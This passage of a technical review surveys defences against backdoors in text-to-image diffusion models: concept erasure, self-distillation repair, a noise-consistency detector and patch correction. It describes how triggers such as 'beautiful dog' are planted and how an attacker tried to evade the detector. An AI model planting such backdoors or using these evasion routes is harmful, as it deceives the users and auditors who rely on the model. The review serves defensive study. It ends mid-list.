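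Guan and colleagues distinguish UFID from Elijah, which judges whether a whole model has a backdoor. Elijah applies to models that generate from noise alone, where defenders can try to reconstruct the trigger from the weights. Zhai and colleagues consider the equivalent search much harder for text, because there are so many possible triggers and the backdoor can be in any of several components.

CLIP's vocabulary contains about 49,000 tokens, so at NaviT2I's speed of 1.2 seconds per prompt, a defender could try each token once in about 17 hours on one graphics card. That is feasible for a widely used checkpoint, but trying every ordered pair would take more than ninety years. The single-token search would work only if the detector recognised the trigger in the test sentence, and "beautiful cat" has no effect until both words are present. Neither search would find the grammatical trigger,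 because it is not in the vocabulary.

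## Do standard concept-erasure methods remove a prompt trigger?

For a defender who knows which word triggers a backdoor, the obvious choice is to try the methods already used to erase artists' styles and nudity. Backdoor researchers have mainly tried ESD, UCE and ReFACT, all from 2023. In *A Comprehensive Survey on Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Kim and Qi (2025) class ESD as fine-tuning, because it trains the denoiser over many small steps, and UCE and ReFACT as closed-form editing, because they calculate the new weights directly from a formula. UCE changes the cross-attention layers and ReFACT changes the text encoder.

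Each method has stopped some prompt-triggered backdoors and failed to stop others. Sometimes the attacker's target no longer appears, but the user still doesn't get the picture the prompt describes.

### ESD: training the model away from a word

Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues (2023), in *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, introduced Erased Stable Diffusion, or ESD. It needs the name of a concept and no pictures. The aim is to make an image x less likely the more strongly it shows the concept c:

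P_θ(x) ∝ P_θ₀(x) / P_θ₀(c | x)^η

Here θ₀ stands for the original weights, θ for the edited ones, and η for the strength of the erasure. Bayes' rule and a logarithm turn this into a statement about noise predictions, which the model can already make. The edited model should respond to the concept's name with

target = ε_θ₀(zₜ, t, ∅) − η · (ε_θ₀(zₜ, t, c) − ε_θ₀(zₜ, t, ∅))

The difference in brackets is what the concept adds to the model's neutral prediction. Ordinary guidance adds a multiple of that difference to make the picture fit the prompt better, while ESD subtracts a multiple of it. *FlowErase-RL* (2026), which uses ESD as a baseline, gives ESD's training loss as the average of ‖ε_θ(zₜ, t, c) − target‖².

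Each training step has three parts:

1. The model under repair partly denoises an image, using the concept's name as the prompt.
2. A frozen copy of the original model predicts the noise in that image twice, once with the name and once with an empty prompt.
3. The program combines the two predictions into the target and nudges the model under repair towards it.

Gandikota and colleagues ran 1,000 such steps with one image each. Their ESD-x version trains only the cross-attention layers, so it mostly affects prompts that contain the name. Their ESD-u version trains the other layers and weakens the concept even when the prompt doesn't mention it. When they erased Van Gogh's style, ESD-u also removed traces of it from other artists' styles, while ESD-x left those nearly unchanged. *Sparse Autoencoder as a Zero-Shot Classifier for Concept Erasing* (2025) prefers ESD-x because ESD-u can badly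 degrade other concepts.

To use ESD on a backdoor, the defender gives it the trigger as the concept and the poisoned model as the frozen copy. The objective fits this task poorly because a repaired trigger should have no effect, but ESD trains the model to reverse the effect. Suppose that for one number in the latent, the poisoned model predicts 0.2 with an empty prompt and 0.9 with the trigger. A repaired model would predict 0.2 for both. With η = 1, ESD's target for the trigger is 0.2 − (0.9 − 0.2) = −0.5, which is as far from 0.2 as the original prediction, but in the opposite direction. This hardly matters for nudity, where the defender is happy to get the opposite.

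### UCE: rewriting the keys and values

Unified Concept Editing, or UCE, involves no training. Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues (2023), in *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models*, recalculate W_K and W_V, the matrices that turn word vectors into the keys and values of cross-attention, in under a minute. The defender supplies a list E of word vectors to edit, each with a new output v*, and a list P of word vectors whose outputs should stay the same. With W₀ as the old matrix, UCE looks for the matrix W that minimises

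Σ_E ‖Wc − v*‖² + Σ_P ‖Wc − W₀c‖²

The solution is

W = (Σ_E v*cᵀ + Σ_P W₀ccᵀ) · (Σ_E ccᵀ + Σ_P ccᵀ)⁻¹

The defender can erase an artist's style by setting v* to the old output for a broader word such as "art". Gandikota and colleagues reduce nudity by setting v* to the output for an empty prompt, which is also the setting used in the tests on triggers.

A small example shows how the formula affects words on neither list. Suppose word vectors have two dimensions and W₀ is the identity matrix, which leaves every vector unchanged. The trigger is t = (1, 0), and its new output is (0, 0), which represents "no effect". The word to preserve is p = (0.6, 0.8).

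1. The left-hand sum is ppᵀ, with rows (0.36, 0.48) and (0.48, 0.64). The trigger adds nothing because its new output is zero.
2. The right-hand sum is ttᵀ + ppᵀ, with rows (1.36, 0.48) and (0.48, 0.64).
3. The inverse of that matrix has rows (1, −0.75) and (−0.75, 2.125).
4. Multiplying the two gives the new W, with rows (0, 0.75) and (0, 1).

This W sends the trigger to (0, 0) and leaves the preserved word at (0.6, 0.8), so it meets both constraints exactly. But it moves a third word, which the defender didn't list, from (0.8, 0.6) to (0.45, 0.6). That word's vector is now a quarter shorter and points in exactly the same direction as the preserved word's. If the third word were "harbour" and the preserved word "boat", the denoiser would receive a shortened version of the "boat" vector for "harbour".

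Adding the damaged word to the preserve list helps only partly, because three constraints can't all hold in two dimensions. The best compromise leaves the trigger at about (0.07, 0), which restores a little of its effect, and moves the two preserved words to (0.76, 0.8) and (0.59, 0.6).

Real word vectors have far more dimensions, 768 in Stable Diffusion v1.4, so UCE can usually meet many constraints at once. But when the list of words is short, it doesn't determine the whole matrix, and the inverse in the formula doesn't exist. *Empty SPACE* (2026), which develops a sparse version of the edit, describes adding a term to the objective that guarantees the inverse exists and also helps to preserve other concepts. With this term, the damage to other words depends on how much their vectors overlap with the trigger's.

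UCE performs well on the ordinary concepts it was designed for. Gandikota and colleagues erased ten kinds of object one at a time, including churches and golf balls, with no preserve list. A classifier's accuracy on pictures of the erased object fell from 78.2% to 2.6% on average, while its accuracy on the other nine increased slightly, from 78.2% to 79.8%. With ESD-u, the figures were 12.6% and 63.2%. UCE also erased 100 artists at once without much harm to image quality, although at 500 artists the FID rose from 14.5 to 72.4.

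### ReFACT: changing the word inside the text encoder

Arad, Orgad and Belinkov (2023) designed *ReFACT* to correct outdated facts, for example by making "the Prince of Wales" produce Prince William instead of Prince Charles. The method changes one matrix in one layer of the text encoder, or 0.24% of the model's parameters. They treat that matrix as a lookup table that takes a key vector representing a phrase and returns a value vector carrying its meaning.

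To get the key k*, ReFACT averages the layer's representation of the phrase's last token over several prompts that contain the phrase. To get the new value v*, it searches for a vector that changes how the encoder summarises the phrase. The summary should come close to that of the desired phrase and stay far from those of unrelated phrases and of the old meaning. ReFACT then writes the pair into the matrix:

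Ŵ = W + (v* − Wk*)(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ / ((C⁻¹k*)ᵀk*)

Multiplying Ŵ by k* gives exactly v*. The matrix C, which Arad and colleagues estimated from Wikipedia text, describes how keys normally vary and keeps the change to the outputs for other keys small.

On a dataset of public roles and appearances, 93.4% of the pictures for an edited phrase showed the new fact, and 95.4% of the pictures for related phrases that the edit shouldn't affect stayed the same. The FID hardly changed. The edits were less precise with faces, where changing one feature could turn the subject into a different person.

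When ReFACT is used to remove a backdoor, the trigger is the phrase to edit and the empty prompt is the meaning it should take on. Because the text encoder runs before the denoiser, editing it with ReFACT can in principle block a backdoor in either part.

### Sixteen triggers

T2IShield was the first paper to test erasure on triggers. Wang and colleagues applied UCE and ReFACT to sixteen backdoors in Stable Diffusion v1.4. Eight were Rickrolling backdoors in the text encoder, with accented or look-alike letters as triggers, and eight were VillanDiffusion backdoors in a LoRA adapter for the denoiser. They tested each trigger with 100 prompts. They also gave the erasure methods each trigger, so the results assume that T2IShield's detection and search stages have already found the right word.

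The evaluation used two scores, the attack success rate and the average similarity to benign. The second score uses CLIP to compare the repaired model's picture with the picture that a harmless version of the prompt produces. The attacker's pictures, which usually have nothing to do with the prompt, scored about 0.5, so a result near 0.5 means the repaired model still isn't producing what the user asked for.

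| Backdoors | Measure | Before | UCE | ReFACT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rickrolling (8) | ASR | 95% | 0% | 0% |
| | Similarity to benign | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.90 |
| VillanDiffusion (8) | ASR | 99% | 41% | 1% |
| | Similarity to benign | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.80 |
| All 16, as published | ASR | 97% | 20% | 1% |
| | Similarity to benign | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.85 |

ReFACT removed nearly every backdoor and brought back pictures close to the benign ones. UCE cut the attack success rate to 20% but barely improved the pictures. Its result on Rickrolling would look perfect if judged by attack success alone. UCE was much faster, taking about five seconds on a consumer graphics card compared with 63 for ReFACT. The published starting similarity of 0.52 is slightly off, since the sixteen individual scores average 0.50, but this doesn't affect the comparison.

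UCE's average of 41% on VillanDiffusion hides a sharp split between triggers:

| VillanDiffusion trigger | ASR after UCE | Similarity after UCE | Similarity after ReFACT |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Vendetta" in square brackets | 0% | 0.60 | 0.78 |
| "github" | 21% | 0.59 | 0.77 |
| "coffee" | 100% | 0.49 | 0.86 |
| "latte" | 5% | 0.52 | 0.83 |
| "anonymous" | 0% | 0.59 | 0.82 |
| "mignneko" | 100% | 0.46 | 0.82 |
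| "kitty" | 100% | 0.46 | 0.81 |
| "trigger" in square brackets | 4% | 0.56 | 0.71 |

The edit had no visible effect on the backdoor for "coffee", "mignneko" and "kitty". For most of the others, it stopped the target from appearing, but the resulting picture was only slightly closer to the benign one.

### Longer triggers reverse the ranking

ReFACT did much worse in a later test with different backdoors. In *Backdoor Sentinel*, Wang and colleagues tried both methods on four attacks, again on Stable Diffusion v1.4. The attacks were BadT2I with a single-token trigger, BadT2I with a whole-sentence trigger, EvilEdit, and a backdoor planted with DreamBooth, a personalisation method. To check for damage, they computed FID on clean prompts against a clean model's pictures, so the values can't be compared with FIDs computed against real photographs.

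| Backdoor | ASR before | ASR, ReFACT | ASR, UCE | Clean FID before | Clean FID, ReFACT | Clean FID, UCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadT2I, one token | 100% | 0.5% | 0.8% | 39.3 | 39.4 | 128.5 |
| BadT2I, sentence | 100% | 74.5% | 0.1% | 41.2 | 41.2 | 46.7 |
| EvilEdit | 46.8% | 37.3% | 0.6% | 36.3 | 36.8 | 112.4 |
| DreamBooth | 92.9% | 81.7% | 91.4% | 54.8 | 54.8 | 73.3 |
| Average | 84.9% | 48.5% | 23.2% | 42.9 | 43.0 | 90.2 |

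ReFACT barely changed ordinary pictures, but it removed only the single-token backdoor. UCE stopped three of the four backdoors, but it left ordinary pictures largely intact only in the case of the sentence trigger. In the other two cases, it badly damaged pictures from prompts without a trigger, as the two-dimensional example would suggest if the trigger's vector overlaps with many others.

The 1% in the T2IShield test therefore applies to short triggers. Most of those sixteen triggers were single characters or single words, and ReFACT also removed the BadT2I backdoor with a one-token trigger. A defender facing a trigger that is a phrase or a sentence can't count on the same result.

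EvilEdit is a special case because it and UCE edit the same matrices. The attack made "beautiful dog" produce the keys and values of "zebra", and UCE then made the phrase produce those of an empty prompt. Wang and colleagues point out that this removes the zebra without bringing back the dog, so the model has nothing definite to draw. They also write that this sharply raises FID on triggered prompts, but their own figures show it falling from 134.5 to 116.1, and the harm is on clean prompts instead.

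Mapping the trigger to an empty prompt causes part of this problem. UCE can map a phrase to any prompt, and EvilEdit is designed to leave the plain word "dog" intact, so a defender could map "beautiful dog" to "dog" instead. That might make the model draw dogs again, though without the effect of "beautiful". The defender would have to recognise what the phrase ought to mean, which is easy for ordinary words and impossible for an invisible character.

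### ESD on a patch and on a style

Vaithinathan Aravindan and colleagues chose ESD as the baseline for their repair method because they considered it the most suitable existing method. They planted two BadT2I backdoors in Stable Diffusion v1.4. One put a patch in the top left corner of the picture, and the other turned the picture black and white. People judged 100 triggered pictures for each backdoor.

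For the patch, they ran ESD for three lengths of time. Before any repair, the poisoned model's CLIP-IQA score was 0.650.

| ESD training | Patch removed | CLIP-IQA |
|---|---|---|
| 200 epochs | 9% | 0.591 |
| 400 epochs | 20% | 0.584 |
| 600 epochs | 13% | 0.588 |

Even the best setting left the patch in four pictures out of five, and the pictures came out blurred. Nearly all the quality loss had already happened by 200 epochs, when only nine pictures were clean. The scores therefore don't really support the trade-off that Vaithinathan Aravindan and colleagues describe, in which short training preserves quality but leaves the backdoor, while long training removes part of it but lowers quality. The gap between 400 and 600 epochs is seven pictures, which could be chance.

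ESD did better on the style backdoor. It removed the black-and-white effect from 59% of the pictures, and quality rose slightly, from 0.702 to 0.714. One possible reason is that ESD pushes the trigger's effect past neutral to its opposite. The opposite of a black-and-white picture is a colourful one, which a judge would count as clean. A patch has no such opposite, and pushing away from it may just disturb the image. If so, the 59% overstates how well ESD removed the link between the trigger and its effect. Comparing the pictures' colours with those produced by the same prompts without the trigger would show whether this is the reason.

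Which layers ESD trains also matters, because BadT2I trains the denoiser itself and the backdoor may depend on layers outside cross-attention. ESD-x can't change those layers. ESD-u can, but it affects images whether or not the prompt contains the trigger, and a patch backdoor needs a repair that applies only when the trigger is present.

### Do triggers fail because they mean nothing?

In *T2IShield*, Wang and colleagues suggest that UCE performs poorly because erasure methods are designed for meaningful words, whereas triggers are usually meaningless tokens. They think such tokens are easier to represent in the text encoder, which ReFACT edits, than in cross-attention, which UCE edits.

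Their own results fit this badly, because whether a trigger means something doesn't predict whether UCE can stop it. UCE failed completely on the everyday words "coffee" and "kitty" but stopped the target for all eight of the odd letters. It also failed on the invented word "mignneko" but nearly succeeded on "latte".

How much meaning a trigger has might still help explain the damage to other pictures. Wang and colleagues repeat the explanation in *Backdoor Sentinel*, where editing a single meaningless token more than tripled the clean FID, while editing a sentence of ordinary words raised it by about five points. A token with little meaning may have a vector made up largely of what all tokens have in common, so changing it changes many other words too. But "beautiful dog" is meaningful, and editing it did almost as much damage. Measuring the overlap between each trigger's vector and those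 of common words would be a simple check.

The location of the backdoor explains more. A Rickrolling encoder replaces the user's prompt with the attacker's hidden one before the vectors reach cross-attention. UCE edits cross-attention, so it can blank out the hidden prompt but cannot recover the user's own words. This would explain why its attack success rate was zero but its similarity was only 0.53. ReFACT edits the encoder itself, early enough for the other words to survive, and its similarity on these triggers was 0.90.

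With VillanDiffusion, the encoder is clean and the denoiser has learned to react to the trigger. CLIP's encoder processes text from left to right, so a trigger alters the vectors of all the tokens after it, including the marker at the end of the prompt. If the denoiser responds to those altered vectors, it can still react to the trigger after UCE has blanked out the trigger's own vectors. That could explain the three complete failures, although it doesn't explain why "coffee" survived and "latte" didn't.

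ReFACT edits the text encoder so that the trigger's signal doesn't reach the denoiser, but the backdoor stays in the denoiser. If the backdoor came from a poisoned LoRA adapter, anyone who loads that adapter with an unedited text encoder reactivates it. The defender would therefore have to distribute the edited encoder too and rely on people using it.

ReFACT's trouble with phrases may come from editing only the last token, which would leave the other tokens able to activate the backdoor. But this can't fully explain the problem, because UCE also aligns only the last token of a phrase and it stopped the sentence trigger.

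Erasing only the exact trigger may also not be enough. Chew, Lu and colleagues (2025), who propose a prompt-rewriting defence called *PEPPER*, report that a backdoor's effects can spread to tokens whose vectors lie near the trigger's. Erasing one word could then leave several similar ones that still work, and a test that uses only the original trigger would miss them.

### Newer erasure methods

Researchers have improved concept erasure a good deal since 2023, but the backdoor studies have mostly tested older methods against triggers. The 2025 and 2026 comparisons described above still used ESD, UCE and ReFACT. In September 2026, Li and colleagues compared NDDL with four earlier defences, including T2IShield but no recent erasure method. Braun and colleagues did test newer erasure methods on backdoored models, but they used them to erase the target rather than the trigger.

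One recent method looks relevant to triggers because it measures what a word does during generation. Moon, Jun and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Unlearning via Cross-Attention Activation Subspaces in Diffusion Models*, present CASE, a closed-form edit like UCE. UCE works from a word's text vector, which is the same at every denoising step. CASE runs short generations and records the output of each cross-attention layer, both for prompts that name the unwanted concept and for prompts the model should keep. It then finds the main directions in each set of recordings. If P_F projects onto the directions to forget and P_R onto those to retain, CASE multiplies W_K and W_V by

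E = I − P_F(I − P_R)

This removes the unwanted directions except where they coincide with directions that should be kept. In a preliminary test, a classifier using the recorded outputs recognised about five times as many unseen descriptions of a concept as one using text vectors.

Moon and colleagues compared CASE with ESD, UCE and other methods on ten concepts, none of which was a backdoor trigger: three artists' styles, three cartoon characters, three celebrities and nudity. CASE had the best overall score in all four categories. It also held up better when an attacker searched for prompts that would bring nudity back. One such search succeeded 99.2% of the time against UCE, 95.8% against ESD and 34.7% against CASE.

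CASE might suit triggers that act inside the denoiser, since its recordings would capture the trigger's effect there, including any effect through other words. But it removes directions from the layer's output for every prompt. If "beautiful dog" produces a zebra, the recordings for that phrase will look like those for a zebra, and the edit could erase zebras even when a user asks for one. Adding zebra prompts to the set to retain would prevent this, but would probably preserve the backdoor too.

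## Can a poisoned model be retrained to ignore its own trigger?

UCE gives a trigger the effect of an empty prompt. ESD, which cleared the patch from only a fifth of the pictures, pushes the model away from the trigger's effect. Neither method trains the model to draw the picture the user asked for. But the poisoned model can draw that picture, because the attacker kept it working normally on prompts without the trigger. A defender who knows the trigger can run the same prompt with and without it, and train the model until the result with the trigger matches the one without it.

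Vaithinathan Aravindan and colleagues based their 2025 repair method, self-knowledge distillation with cross-attention guidance (SKD-CAG), on this idea. In ordinary knowledge distillation, a small "student" network learns to imitate the outputs of a larger "teacher". In SKD-CAG, the poisoned model is the teacher when it receives the clean prompt and the student when it receives the triggered one.

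### Two losses and one update

The first loss compares the noise that the teacher and the student predict:

L_pred = (1 / WHC) · Σ (P_teacher − P_student)²

P is the predicted noise, and W, H and C are its width, height and number of channels. The second loss compares their cross-attention maps, one for each of the N tokens in the prompt:

L_attn = (1 / NWH) · Σ (M_teacher − M_student)²

W and H are now the width and height of the maps, and the sum runs over every position in every map. SKD-CAG minimises a weighted average of the two losses:

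L = (1 − α) · L_pred + α · L_attn

To see what one update does, suppose the triggered prompt is the trigger followed by "castle", and the picture has two positions and one channel. The teacher predicts noise of (0.2, −0.4) and the student predicts (0.8, −0.4). The attention map for "castle" is (0.3, 0.7) in the teacher and (0.1, 0.7) in the student. The student's map for the trigger is (0.6, 0.2), and the defender wants it to be (0, 0).

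1. The noise predictions differ by 0.6 in one place, so L_pred = 0.6² / 2 = 0.18.
2. The attention maps differ in three places, so L_attn = (0.6² + 0.2² + 0.2²) / 4 = 0.11.
3. With α = 0.5, the total loss is 0.145.
4. A gradient step of size 1 moves the wrong noise value from 0.8 to 0.5. It moves the trigger's map to (0.45, 0.15) and the map for "castle" to (0.15, 0.7).
5. The total loss is now about 0.053.

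Real training can't adjust these numbers directly. It changes the denoiser's weights, which affect all the numbers at once, so training takes many small steps. SKD-CAG doesn't change the text encoder because BadT2I, the attack it was designed to counter, puts the backdoor in the denoiser.

### What should the trigger's attention map look like?

The teacher's prompt doesn't contain the trigger, so the teacher has no attention map for it. Vaithinathan Aravindan and colleagues tried three substitutes. A map of random noise scatters the trigger's attention across the picture. An all-black map reduces that attention towards zero. For the third, they put a random word in the clean prompt where the trigger would have been and used that word's map.

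They tested the method on the same two BadT2I backdoors used to test ESD, the corner patch and the black-and-white style, and scored it the same way. Each version of the repair ran for 75 epochs.

| Repair | Patch removed | CLIP-IQA, patch model | Style removed | CLIP-IQA, style model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.650 | – | 0.702 |
| Fine-tuning on the original clean images | 97% | 0.674 | 81% | 0.637 |
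| Self-distillation without attention loss | 97% | 0.693 | 90% | 0.705 |
| SKD-CAG, noise target | 100% | 0.689 | 85% | 0.714 |
| SKD-CAG, blank target | 98% | 0.707 | 93% | 0.716 |
| SKD-CAG, random words | 45% | 0.668 | 76% | 0.712 |

Self-distillation did at least as well as fine-tuning on the original clean images, so the model's own clean behaviour was a good enough teacher.

The noise and blank targets performed much as BadT2I's attention maps would suggest. Scattering a patch trigger's attention breaks its link to the corner. A style trigger's attention is already scattered, so only a blank map weakens it much. Using random words as targets did worse than using no attention loss, possibly because a real word's map still gives the trigger some region of the picture to influence.

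The noise-prediction loss accounts for most of the backdoor removal. Adding the best attention target for each backdoor produced only three more clean pictures per hundred, a difference small enough to be chance. The two headline results, 100% and 93%, also come from different targets, and a defender who doesn't know what the trigger does would have to choose one in advance. The blank map looks like the safer choice, at 98% and 93%.

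A separate test varied α, the weight on the attention loss, for the patch backdoor. Removal was 97% at α = 0.3, 100% at 0.5, 90% at 0.7 and 0% at 1, where only the attention loss remains. (The test used 50 prompts, so a rate of 97% isn't possible with one picture per prompt.) The failure at α = 1 makes sense because an attention map controls where a word acts on the picture. The values V carry what the word contributes, so a model can match the teacher's maps and still draw the patch.

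Vaithinathan Aravindan and colleagues also argue that the attention loss helps keep the rest of the picture intact. In their sample images, self-distillation alone removes the patch but noticeably changes the scene, while SKD-CAG stays close to the unpoisoned model's output. They didn't measure this resemblance, and a good-looking image of the wrong scene would still score high on CLIP-IQA. The similarity test in *T2IShield* would have been a better check.

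Giving the attention loss more weight at the noisy early steps, when the model sets the image's layout, made the samples look slightly better, but traces of the backdoor remained.

### Working from half a trigger

Detectors often recover only part of a long trigger, so Vaithinathan Aravindan and colleagues repeated the patch repair with each word of the trigger "New Trigger" separately. Training on "New" alone removed the patch from 99% of the pictures, and training on "Trigger" alone from 95%. Image quality was slightly higher than with the full phrase.

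This is encouraging, but it probably depends on how the attacker built the backdoor. Each word probably activated part of the backdoor, because if "New" had no effect by itself, the teacher's and student's outputs would have nearly matched from the start and the student would have had little to unlearn. But EvilEdit's trigger words are harmless on their own, so a defender who knew only the "beautiful" in "beautiful cat" might train the model to ignore that word and leave the backdoor in place. The test also covered only the patch, and half of a two-word phrase reveals more of the trigger than one word from a sentence.

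### Where self-teaching breaks down

SKD-CAG has been tested on only two backdoors, both from one attack family, in a model released in 2022. It would probably do no better than UCE at restoring the right picture against Rickrolling, because the user's own words may never reach the denoiser. Its noise-prediction loss should adapt fairly easily to newer models that use a transformer, but its attention loss relies on the U-Net's cross-attention maps, as T2IShield does.

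The method also assumes that the trigger adds nothing to the prompt's meaning, so that deleting it leaves the correct request. This is true of an invisible character, but not of "beautiful dog", which an EvilEdit backdoor turns into a zebra. If the defender deletes the phrase from "a beautiful dog on a beach", the teacher draws an empty beach, and the student learns to ignore "beautiful dog". Deleting only "beautiful" would bring back a dog, but as with UCE, the defender would have to know what the phrase should mean. For "stop sign", there may be no shorter phrase that keeps the meaning.

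SKD-CAG's losses apply only to triggered prompts, so they don't directly stop the model's responses to clean prompts from drifting. *Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) adds a term to limit this drift in UNMASK, a similar repair for models that produce text by filling in many masked words in parallel. UNMASK first identifies the trigger, then trains the poisoned model for 600 steps on 512 ordinary prompts. The model learns to match the answer that a frozen copy of itself gives to each clean prompt, both when the trigger is added to its own prompt and when it isn't. Across 40 backdoored models, the average attack success rate fell from 95% to 1%, while the average rating of clean answers went from 3.57 to 3.56 out of 5. The term for clean prompts could easily be added to SKD-CAG.

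### Finding the moment when the backdoor acts

In *Backdoor Sentinel*, from February 2026, Wang and colleagues combine detection with a repair method that doesn't require knowing the trigger. They assume that a company runs an image service on a downloaded checkpoint and an outside auditor checks the model. The company keeps the weights secret but gives the auditor a log of the noise predictions made during generation.

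The detector measures how much the prediction changes from one denoising step to the next:

TNCₜ = mean squared difference between ε̂ₜ and ε̂ₜ₋₁

TNC stands for temporal noise consistency. With an ordinary prompt, neighbouring predictions stay similar. A trigger forces the picture away from its normal course, and the difference jumps at certain steps. The auditor runs 500 clean prompts to find the mean μₜ and standard deviation σₜ at each step, then flags a prompt if any checked step has

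TNCₜ > μₜ + kₜσₜ

The detector checks the first 60% of the process. Its multiplier kₜ is 2.5 where clean prompts vary most and rises to 6 where they vary least. If clean prompts average 0.010 at some step, with a standard deviation of 0.002, then k = 2.5 gives a limit of 0.015, and a value of 0.018 would raise an alarm. A fixed multiplier would cause false alarms in the steadier later steps if it were low, or miss real anomalies early on if it were high.

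On Stable Diffusion v1.4, its accuracy averaged 86.1% over five attacks, compared with 75.1% for NaviT2I, the best earlier detector in the comparison. It reached 96.2% on VillanDiffusion but only about 75% on EvilEdit and on a DreamBooth backdoor (guessing gives 50%). On Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, which has a transformer denoiser, Wang and colleagues tested only BadT2I and had to measure changes in the latent instead of the predicted noise. Accuracy was 76.7% for a one-token trigger and 85.4% for a sentence. NaviT2I scored about 51% on both, although its developers had good results on Stable Diffusion 3.5 with a different attack.

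### Repairing from one flagged prompt

The repair starts from a single prompt that the detector has flagged.

1. A language model, DeepSeek-R1, writes 100 longer versions of the prompt. It adds text before and after the original words but leaves them intact, so the trigger stays in every version without anyone having to identify it.
2. A clean reference model and the poisoned model each draw a picture for every version.
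3. The program adds noise to both pictures and trains the poisoned model to treat them differently.

The training uses two losses:

L_ref = ‖ε_θ(x_ref,t, t, c) − ε‖²

L_decouple = cos(ε_θ(x_ref,t, t, c), ε_θ(x_poison,t, t, c))

Here c is the triggered prompt, and x_ref,t and x_poison,t are the reference and poisoned pictures with noise added. L_ref is the usual diffusion training loss, which teaches the model to draw the reference picture in response to the triggered prompt. L_decouple is the cosine similarity between the model's predictions for the two pictures, and reducing it disrupts the path to the attacker's target. The total loss is L_ref + 0.1 · L_decouple.

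Training covers only the part of the image-generation process where the detector found signs of a backdoor, which was the first 20% for BadT2I and the first 60% for EvilEdit and DreamBooth. It takes 50 updates, or about three minutes on an A100 data-centre graphics card.

| Backdoor | Detection accuracy | ASR before | ASR after | Clean FID before | Clean FID after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadT2I, one token | 93.8% | 100% | 0% | 39.3 | 43.5 |
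| BadT2I, sentence | 91.2% | 100% | 0% | 41.2 | 46.6 |
| EvilEdit | 74.4% | 46.8% | 4% | 36.3 | 44.4 |
| DreamBooth | 74.9% | 92.9% | 2% | 54.8 | 35.1 |

The average attack success rate fell to 1.5%, compared with 23.2% for UCE and 48.5% for ReFACT on the same four backdoors. Both losses contributed, as did applying them only at certain denoising steps. The average rate was 39.2% with L_ref alone and 29.7% with both losses applied at every step. Applying both at every step could still remove the sentence backdoor almost completely, but it took 200 updates and raised the clean FID to 50.6.

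The results on EvilEdit show the benefit of an outside teacher. The reference model draws a dog when the prompt contains "beautiful dog", so the poisoned model relearns to draw a dog for that phrase. The FID on triggered prompts fell to 60.1, compared with 116.1 after UCE.

The effect on ordinary pictures is harder to judge. The average clean FID hardly changed, from 42.9 before the repair to 42.4 after, but three models got worse by four to eight points and one improved by almost twenty. The score also measures closeness to a clean reference model, and the training pictures came from a clean Stable Diffusion v1.4, so the repair could improve the FID by making the model more like v1.4. That would be a loss for a company whose checkpoint is valuable because it differs from v1.4.

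In a small test, the one-token BadT2I repair only slightly reduced the model's ability to imitate painting styles. The share of pictures that showed the requested style fell from 94% to 91% for Van Gogh, from 82% to 80% for Picasso and from 64% to 61% for ukiyo-e, a style of Japanese print. Another AI model, Qwen3-VL, judged the pictures. The base model already knew all three styles, so the test doesn't show whether a company's own additions would survive the repair.

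The reference can be a different model from the one being repaired. Wang and colleagues used Stable Diffusion v1.4 to repair SDXL, its larger successor. This reduced the attack success rate to zero for both BadT2I backdoors, 5.5% for EvilEdit and 2.5% for DreamBooth, but raised the clean FID by up to six points.

### What the method needs, and how an attacker might respond

SKD-CAG needs no second model, but it works only if the trigger is known. *Backdoor Sentinel* offers a repair for when the trigger is unknown, using a clean model as a reference. Wang and colleagues require only that this model behave normally on the flagged prompt, which the company can check by looking at a few pictures. For most checkpoints built on a well-known base model, the base model itself would be suitable. The company also needs a prompt that actually contains a trigger, and the detector is wrong about a quarter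 of the time on EvilEdit and DreamBooth. Nobody has compared the two repairs directly, though both removed the BadT2I patch from v1.4.

The auditor needs honest logs from the company and must know its settings. Changing the guidance scale, which controls how strongly the picture follows the prompt, changes the size of the noise predictions. Detection became much less reliable when the auditor's baseline of 500 clean runs used a scale of 7.5 and the service used another value. Keeping a separate baseline for each scale fixed this.

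Wang and colleagues also tried to defeat their own detector. They trained a backdoor with an extra penalty on changes between neighbouring noise predictions, which would hide the jump. As the penalty grew, detection got worse, but so did the model's pictures, with or without the trigger. They then trained a backdoor only on the last 40% of generation, which the detector doesn't check. It never worked, because by then the model is only refining details. A backdoor trained only on the first 60% worked every time, and the detector's accuracy was above 93%. Both timing tests used BadT2I, whose patch has to appear early, so a backdoor that changes only fine texture might behave differently.

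### Can removing one backdoor weaken others?

A checkpoint may contain several backdoors, and both repairs start from a known one. Experiments on language models, not image models, suggest that removing a known backdoor can weaken unknown ones. In *Backdoor Collapse*, Lin, Yu and colleagues (2025) planted their own backdoors in poisoned models and then trained them away, which cut the original attacks' average success rate to 4.41%. In *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense*, Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues (2026) cut the success rate to 7% or less with a single planted backdoor, but the method barely worked when the hidden backdoor had a different goal from the planted one. In *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026) removed one of eight backdoors at a time, which sometimes suppressed others too, although those that produced a fixed sentence mostly survived.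 All eight triggers were strings of three unusual words, so the models may partly have learned to ignore such strings.

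## How are spatial patterns removed?

A backdoor that puts a patch in one corner of a picture usually leaves the rest intact, so a defender could try to correct only that corner. If the trigger is a mark in the starting noise, the defender must first reconstruct the mark from the model's behaviour.

### Correcting a patch in the picture

*Backdoor Defense in Diffusion Models via Spatial Attention Unlearning* (Jha, Aravindan and colleagues, 2025) describes SAU, a method for removing BadT2I's patches. Like SKD-CAG, which some of the same researchers developed, SAU assumes that the defender knows the trigger phrase and that the poisoned model still generates the right image when the phrase is absent.

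1. The defender runs the model on prompts with and without the trigger and records the latents, h_p for the poisoned pictures and h_c for the clean ones.
2. Averaging each set and subtracting gives the trigger's typical effect, h_t = μ_p − μ_c.
3. The size of that difference at each position, A = ‖h_t‖₂, forms an activation map, which is large where the patch appears.
4. For a new picture, the program computes the cosine similarity between its latent and the activation map. This gives a similarity map S.
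5. The program makes two masks from S. The primary mask m_p is 1 wherever S exceeds a threshold τ₁ and 0 elsewhere. The secondary mask m_s does the same with a blurred copy of S and a threshold τ₂, so it also covers the area around the patch.
6. A sigmoid function, σ((m − 0.5)·β), is meant to soften the edges of both masks.
7. The program blends the clean latent into the poisoned one where the masks are high.
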